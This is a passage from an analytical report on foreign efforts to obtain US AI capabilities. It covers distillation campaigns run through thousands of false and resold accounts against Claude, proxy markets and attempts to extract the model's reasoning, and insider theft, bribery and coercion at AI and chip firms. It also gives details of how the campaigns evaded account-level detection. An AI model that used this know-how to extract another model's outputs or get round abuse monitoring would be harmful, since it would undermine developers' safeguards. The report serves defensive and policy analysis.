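Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 each. The separate figures for the three companies add up to slightly more, about 16.55 million, which gives 690. A programmer working with an AI coding tool can get through that many in a few days, so an employee who reviewed one average account would probably see a fairly busy customer and move on. (The average does hide a wide spread. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so if it had fewer than a thousand, each handled more than 3,400.)

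Reading individual requests may not help either, because many honest customers write similar ones. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently from real data. Variations of such a prompt revealed the campaign because they arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated rhythm. An investigator can discover a shared payment method only by comparing accounts, however carefully each one was checked.

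Anthropic's later disclosures allow the same division for other campaigns. The company described a campaign by people linked to Alibaba in a June 2026 letter to two US senators, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds figures for Moonshot, Zhipu (a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.AI) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

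| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | about 860 | about 860 |
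| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 | about 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | about 770,000 | about 2,800 | about 280 |

A Moonshot account made six exchanges a day, fewer than many people make on a personal subscription. An Alibaba account at the peak sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock. No person types at that rate all day and night, but a business that has built Claude into its own software might easily send that many requests. A company that wants more answers has to open more accounts or send more requests from each one, which makes each account more conspicuous. Making accounts harder to open therefore pushes the company towards traffic that a developer can spot.

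How much an identity check would add depends on how the proxy service got the account. A careful check may catch an invented name with a stolen credit card. But Anthropic says that proxy services also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the developer. Those accounts belong to legitimate companies that would pass any check. Checks also drive away some customers. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Anthropic has so far tightened verification mainly where it saw the most abuse, including accounts for education, start-ups and security research, and asks other customers for proof of identity when their activity looks suspicious.

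Banning accounts one at a time works badly for the same reason that checking them one at a time does. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation before it acts.

A developer that compares all its own accounts still sees only part of a campaign, because the companies spread their requests over several developers and cloud platforms. In September 2026, a joint advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommended that AI companies compare activity across these developers and platforms. According to yam News, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun cooperating through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

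### The market in resold access

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the size of the resale market. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. According to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), the services also accept WeChat and Alipay, and often charge less than the developers. Payments from wallets the firm suspects are Chinese rise in the days after a new American model comes out, though Chainalysis says it cannot confirm why from its data.

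Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a reason to stress cryptocurrency's role. By its own count, 60 per cent of the services did not take cryptocurrency, so tracing it would not expose their customers. The firm also describes the services as a way around a US government ban, but the restriction on access to Claude comes mostly from Anthropic's own policy.

Customers other than AI companies also buy this access. Anthropic describes a platform that let dozens of life-science researchers use Claude from countries where the company offers no service, and a Chinese studio that used resold access to run thousands of invented personalities on dating apps. When a distillation campaign shares a proxy with customers like these, their traffic helps hide it.

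Some proxy services also save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts it bought from such vendors. If so, SenseTime obtained some of Claude's answers without needing an account to collect them. The customers who asked the questions may not have known that their exchanges were being saved.

The buyers of resold access can also be cheated. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that CISPA, a German research centre, tested a proxy that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. The proxy answered 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 84 per cent through Google's own service. It was probably passing requests to a cheaper model. An AI company that bought transcripts from such a seller would be training on the output of a different model from the one it had paid for.

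According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect other people's exchanges with them for training. Of the distillation cases, this one most resembles the use of front companies to buy chips, and a check on the shell company's beneficial owner might have revealed the connection. The same check would not help with an independent reseller, which has no hidden owner but does not disclose its customers.

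Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. One request, to analyse surveillance footage, came from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military and who believed Moonshot's Kimi model was doing the analysis. To exclude this user, an American developer that bars military users in China would have had to identify someone who didn't know they were using its model.

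### Other disclosures and the US government's response

Other companies had complained before Anthropic did. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and those of other American companies, "including through new, obfuscated methods", Defense One (2026) reports. Google disclosed a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, well under 1 per cent of the number that Anthropic reported that month.

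In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He named no companies and promised to share intelligence with American developers. A week earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). In a June memorandum, the president told government agencies to form partnerships with AI companies against distillation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

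The three agencies went furthest in the September advisory, which said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another Chinese company, StepFun, had been extracting data from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models.

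Little of this has yet changed what the companies may legally do. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, yet Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to it that summer. This isn't surprising, since export controls have mostly not restricted the use of closed models.

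Publicity doesn't seem to have deterred Alibaba either. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June in its letter to the senators, and over 151 million between May and July in its September report. If it counted the same way both times, at least 120 million came after 5 June. But some of the increase may be earlier traffic that Anthropic only recognised later.

### What the accused and the sceptics say

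Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Anthropic agrees, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with taking data without authorisation. Some of the signatories release open models or sell hardware to people who run them, so they would lose from a broad restriction, but the distinction is sound. China's commerce ministry also defended distillation in September, calling it a neutral method used worldwide. It called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

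It is also legally unclear what the companies did wrong. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described the sceptical reaction to its claims. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies prefer lobbying to litigation because neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. Anthropic can most easily show a breach of its own terms of service. A proxy operator who pays with a stolen credit card commits a crime under almost any law, but to hold the AI company using the proxy responsible, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew.

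Critics have also pointed out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained on pirated books. This is a fair reason to withhold sympathy, but it is irrelevant to whether the accounts were false.

More seriously, outsiders cannot check most of the attributions. Anthropic holds the request data, competes with the companies it accuses, and cites distillation in its arguments for stricter chip controls. Proxy networks can also lead to honest mistakes. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second group were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator relying only on shared infrastructure could blame one customer of a proxy for another's traffic. Data that points to named researchers is much better evidence than shared infrastructure.

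The accused companies have offered little rebuttal. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later. Tian attributed the claims to American anxiety about losing technological dominance (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

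The US agencies might have settled some of these doubts with their own evidence, but parts of their advisory are careless. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those American models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and well after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but that wouldn't explain the dates the agencies give.

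There is a similar problem with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July Kratsios accused the company of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September advisory repeated the accusation. Yet Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up. It says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The government may know something that Anthropic left out, but the public evidence that K3 was distilled from Fable is weak.

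It seems very likely that Chinese AI companies used false accounts to collect American models' answers in large quantities. Three American developers have separately reported such attempts, and Anthropic's account is detailed. The exact totals for each company are less certain, as is any claim about which answers were used to train which model.

### How much a model learns from another's answers

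Early research suggested that models trained on a stronger model's answers improve less than they appear to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and had barely improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

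Results were much better once the training data included a strong model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. For its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples written with R1, its own model. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning instead. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), got a large improvement in mathematics from just 1,000 questions with reasoning taken from a Google model.

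These experiments explain why the campaigns went after Claude's reasoning. They also suggest that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the harm. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are sixteen times as many as the examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 could be valuable if it chose them well. A defence that stopped nine tenths of Alibaba's traffic between May and July would still have let through 15 million exchanges. (Many exchanges do not become training examples, so the comparison is rough.)

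But the models that improved so much in these experiments were far weaker than their teachers. A company whose own model is already close to the best has less to gain, and DeepSeek concluded in its paper that going beyond the current limits may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected can produce significant gains, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges hardly mention them. It published no figures for either finding. The White House made a more guarded claim in its April memo, that distillation lets foreign actors release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at much lower cost.

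Zhipu sought a particular skill, hacking. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, it collected answers to hacking exercises from another American company's best model and had Claude grade them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. The sequence suggests that the American models may have helped. But Zhipu's researchers had written the exercises themselves from public data on software flaws, and nobody outside the company knows how well its model would have done without the collected answers and Claude's grading.

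The best evidence of how much distillation helps may be what happens when it gets harder. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful, and has made it harder to trick the model into revealing its full reasoning. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It did release a smaller model that month, which it says matches much larger ones because of a new design. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work, though it fits the view that distillation saves them time and money. The same article suggests that computing power matters more, since Moonshot expects the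 gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to chips overseas.

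## Insiders who are bribed, recruited or planted

A barred company can use false accounts to get answers from a closed model and front companies to get chips, but neither method gets it the model weights or an AI developer's unpublished know-how. To get those, it has to break into the developer's systems or use an insider, a person whose job gives them trusted access to a firm's or university's systems, decisions or premises. Insiders can also help it get chips, because an employee who decides whether customers are genuine can approve one that isn't.

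An outsider bribes an insider by giving or promising a benefit in return for misusing their access. The benefit may be cash, a job or a favour to a relative. A rival that offers an engineer a higher salary for future work isn't bribing anyone, even if the engineer knows a lot about how the old employer trains its models. The law generally lets people take their skill and experience to a new job, but not documents or trade secrets. It is hard to decide whether an engineer's memory of which training method worked is experience or a trade secret, so lawsuits tend to be about files. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential material before leaving for OpenAI.

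| Kind of insider | What the insider gets | Whom the insider deceives | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed employee | A benefit from an outsider, for misusing access | The employer | Twitter, Coinbase |
| Employee who joins a rival | A salary for future work | Nobody, if no files or secrets come along | Ordinary hiring |
| Employee who steals on their own initiative | Whatever the material later brings in | The employer | Linwei Ding at Google |
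| Planted employee | A salary, and the access that comes with the job | The employer, from the first interview | North Korean remote workers |
| Seller who hides a barred customer | Sales, and whatever the seller earns from them | The employer's compliance staff, and officials | Super Micro, as alleged |

What insiders can provide depends on their job. Some engineers at an AI developer can copy model weights, and a chip designer can copy designs. A support agent may be able to look up a customer's passport or hand over credentials that let an outsider pose as a customer. A sales manager can vouch for a buyer. Some insiders only have to keep quiet, like a warehouse clerk who notices that a customer's servers leave again the day after they arrive. Silence is probably the hardest of these to prove, since it leaves no copied file or false signature.

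### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. They described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models, including its own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He took no model weights and, as far as the trial showed, was not bribed.

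Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that, according to prosecutors, the thefts of Google's files began while the first company was courting him. That looks a little like recruiting an insider, but a job offer is a bribe only if the company wanted the files in return. Ding seems to have taken them mainly for his own benefit, and he kept them when he started his own company.

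Google's controls did not stop the uploads for about a year, partly because Ding was allowed to read much of what he copied. The 2024 indictment says Google found the early uploads only in December 2023, when it searched its logs after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It also says a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the entry records showed him at work.

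In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state, and pointed out that he had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai.

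Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient and threw out former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions in August. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties and that the evidence only suggested that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

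The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Such a short sentence may not deter someone who expects to use stolen documents to start a valuable company.

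In October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on companies that might have profited from the theft. These were Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three related entities. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department did not have to prove that the Chinese government was involved, which prosecutors had failed to do two months earlier.

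### Paid to look up records at Twitter and Coinbase

From 2013 to 2015, Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa. His job gave him a tool that could retrieve users' private, identifying data, as Collins explains on the legal website SCOTUSblog. Abouammo gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who posted on Twitter, and the official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a legal note published for federal public defenders.

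A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025)). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for giving the FBI a false invoice. He had made the invoice at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have brought that charge there rather than in California (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)). The ruling left in place his conviction for acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

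Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia that December and has not been tried. Neither man was especially senior, but both were useful because Twitter let many employees see private data, including some who rarely needed it.

In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support agents overseas to copy customers' records. The criminals could use the records to pose as Coinbase and trick those customers into sending them money. The theft affected 69,461 people. The records included home addresses and images of passports and driving licences, but the agents had no access to passwords or funds. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information. It estimated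 that the incident would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

The bribes were tiny by comparison. A lawsuit against TaskUs, a contractor that employed some of the agents, alleges that one of them photographed records for $200 a picture. A support agent on a modest wage in a country far from head office is much cheaper to bribe than an AI researcher who owns valuable shares in their company.

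Coinbase had the passport images because financial regulation requires it to identify its customers. An AI developer that starts to demand identity documents will also have to protect them, and somebody who bribes its support staff could use the stolen documents to open false accounts elsewhere. Identity checks may still do more good than harm, but they create a risk for everyone who passes them honestly.

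### North Korean workers under false names

An outsider who gets their own person hired does not need to bribe an employee. North Korea has done this on a large scale by getting its nationals remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Much of their pay goes to the North Korean government. An accomplice in the United States typically receives the company's laptop and keeps it running, so the worker appears to log in from there. In July 2025 a judge sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

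In July 2024 KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains people in computer security, said it had hired one of these workers, a North Korean, as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph to pass four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed the deception when the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software, and says the worker did not reach any of its data.

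In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that an overseas member of a North Korean worker scheme had opened files belonging to a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files, opened in early 2024, included technical data under American arms-export controls. The public record doesn't show a North Korean worker reaching the weights of a leading AI model.

Most of these North Korean workers seem to want the salary, and some do the job reasonably well. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that they were using Claude to pass interviews and do the work, so an applicant no longer needs years of training to look competent. But a worker who wants the salary has the same access as one sent to steal, and some, after losing their jobs, have threatened to publish data they copied from their employers.

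An employer's identity check closely resembles a customer check, and an applicant can defeat it by supplying genuine details that belong to somebody else. Meeting new employees in person stops most of these schemes, but not a spy who applies under their own name with real qualifications.

### Super Micro, and a seller's own reasons to cheat

The 2026 Super Micro case is harder to classify. In March prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who ran business development, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They allege that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and that the group then diverted large numbers of them to China. About $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025, according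 to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

As the company's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the customer seemed to have enough data-centre space for the servers. The group also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to count, and some of these were allegedly there again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

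The compliance staff were right to ask whether this customer had anywhere to put so many servers. If the allegations are true, two senior colleagues, Liaw and Chang, made sure the staff got a false answer. Better customer checks would have helped only if they had been carried out by someone Liaw and Chang could not influence.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men deceived it too.

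The Justice Department's account of the March charges does not mention a Chinese buyer paying Liaw or Chang personally. The US attorney described the motive as "all to drive sales and generate revenues". Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly sought out Chinese customers themselves, whereas in an ordinary bribery the outsider approaches the insider. Chinese buyers will pay almost any price, so a co-founder whose job is to increase sales can be tempted to supply them without a bribe.

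Shuwei Shao, who was indicted in December, allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed. His alleged co-conspirators include Liaw and Chang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao's company makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026). So at least one Chinese party was allegedly an organiser as well as a customer. Money paid to Super Micro for servers isn't a bribe to its staff, but it would become one if prosecutors showed that some of it came back to Liaw and Chang.

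On the present evidence, the seller's own incentives are enough to explain the alleged scheme. An employer that tries to prevent such schemes by looking for secret foreign contacts and unexplained wealth might therefore find nothing odd about an executive who is getting rich from record sales.

A separate case in Taiwan looks more like corruption for personal gain. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two people from Super Micro's. The group allegedly ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, using false documents that said the servers would stay in a rented facility in Taiwan. Taipei Times (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached customers in China and that customs officials stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities.

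Nvidia's rules required staff to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang, the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. The manager allegedly vouched for a customer check so that the order would go through, and the Super Micro managers allegedly agreed to share the proceeds (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026)). If so, the two Super Micro managers sold their help, but the public account is less clear about the Nvidia manager's motive. This is the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). Super Micro says the arrests resulted from its cooperation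 with the authorities.

### Could a state buy the weights?

As of December 2026, there is no public case of a foreign state bribing staff of a leading AI developer to hand over model weights. Such a case might well stay secret, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place and a developer that discovered the theft might choose not to disclose it. But the parts of such a crime have each happened separately. A Saudi official paid an employee of a technology company, and a Google engineer took plans for AI supercomputers.

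Insiders have also sold dangerous software to foreign buyers. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker that had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), this was the first use of the law that the department later applied to Ding's company. Like model weights, the tools were files that a trusted employee could copy, and their employer had strong reasons to protect them.

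Much of the current thinking about this threat comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing its staff, extorting them and getting an attacker's own candidate hired. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

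| Level | Attacker that the defences should probably stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
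| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders first appear at SL3. Bribery can also occur at any higher level, since a state can pay an insider and support that person with hackers and forged papers. An SL3 attacker could easily afford the $300,000 that Abouammo received. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

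Some developers have since made commitments that partly follow this scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to plan for insider threats when they set their security goals.

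Anthropic has its own scale, whose numbers are easy to confuse with RAND's. It applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. But shortly before the release, it had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore does not cover an engineer who works on the systems that handle weights and has taken a bribe from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic was open about the change, and a company should not promise protection that it can't provide. But the exclusion covers the insiders whom a foreign state would most want to recruit. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement in giving SL5 as an example of a safeguard that one company could not achieve alone.

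### What employers can do

RAND's first recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and to let fewer people reach them. Many researchers need to run a model, but few need to copy it, so a developer can give most of them an interface that returns results without exposing the weights. Limiting access would also have helped at Twitter, where a partnerships manager could look up dissidents' private data. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects and required fingerprint scans for some rooms.

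If two people must approve each access to the weights, an outsider has to corrupt both, or corrupt one and deceive the other. This makes bribery more expensive and much riskier, because the first recruit has to sound out a colleague who may report the approach. The rule is weaker where several colleagues already share a motive, as prosecutors allege was the case in Taiwan. It also slows research, so busy staff may begin to approve requests without reading them.

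Vetting works best against planted employees with false identities. It would probably have missed Ding and Abouammo, who used their own names and whose offences began after they had been in the job for some time. A periodic review of outside jobs and business interests might have caught Ding, who was acting as chief executive of another company while Google paid him. (Vetting can also discourage good applicants if it treats a nationality or a family abroad as evidence of disloyalty.)

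Employees need to know whom to tell if an outsider tries to bribe or recruit them, and to trust that reporting it won't end their career. These reports are valuable because the first offer often comes before anyone has stolen anything. Contractors need the same way to report offers, as the Coinbase case shows, because they may handle sensitive records without feeling much loyalty to the company whose customers they serve.

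For companies that sell chips, the most important measure is to keep salespeople from overruling the staff who check customers. A compliance officer who could stop a shipment, with only an independent board member able to reverse the decision, would be in a much stronger position than Super Micro's staff allegedly were. The person who visits a customer's data centre should also have no stake in the sale.

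These measures protect weights better than know-how. A leading model's weights make up a very large file, so a developer can make copying them slow and conspicuous by limiting how fast data can leave its network. Such a limit would do little to stop the theft of documents like Ding's 2,000 pages, which would fit in one or two email attachments.

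## Insiders who are threatened or legally compelled

A bribe only works on someone who wants what the outsider is offering, but an engineer who would never sell an employer's secrets might still hand them over to keep a parent out of prison. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener defines the term as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and points out that people normally bear less blame for what they do under it. The difference between bribery and coercion also matters to an employer, because a coerced employee would usually prefer to refuse and may welcome help doing so.

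### Telling a threat from an offer

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline, roughly what would have happened without the proposal. In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, a threat makes a person worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept.

Choosing the baseline is hard. Nozick started from the normal and expected course of events. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a poorer offer. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a harder case, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to stop if the slave does something in return. This is an offer because it improves on what the slave has come to expect, but it is a threat to continue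 the beatings if the baseline is how the slave ought to be treated. Alan Wertheimer therefore judged proposals mainly by what a person has a right to, though *Notes to Coercion* explains that he thought different baselines suit different questions.

To decide whether an official's proposal is a threat, an employer should probably compare it with how the employee's family ought to be treated (the moral baseline), because a government may have been mistreating them for years. Suppose officials have long refused an engineer's brother a passport, and one of them now hints that he will get it if the engineer answers a few technical questions. If the brother was entitled to the passport all along, the official is threatening to keep it from him, even though the family might experience the proposal as a favour.

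Many approaches to insiders would combine a bribe with a threat. For example, a Chinese company might offer an engineer in California twice their current salary, and the recruiter might mention that officials in the engineer's home town have been asking about the engineer's parents and would be pleased if the engineer accepted. The salary is an offer, because an engineer who turns it down keeps the old job. The remark about the parents is a threat if refusing would bring them trouble, but it could also be clumsy small talk, so the recruiter can deny having threatened anyone. If the engineer gives in and takes the money, an investigator who looks only at the bank account will see a bribe. The outsider also has reason to pay someone who is already frightened, because a person who has accepted money will find it harder to report the approach to the security team.

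### Three kinds of pressure

An outsider can threaten an insider directly, pressure the insider's family abroad, or rely on a law that requires the insider to help.

Employees of any nationality can face direct threats, including violence and blackmail. A Google engineer told The New York Times that a woman who approached him at a gym in 2026 claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). An affair that begins this way can later be used for blackmail, though nobody had threatened this engineer.

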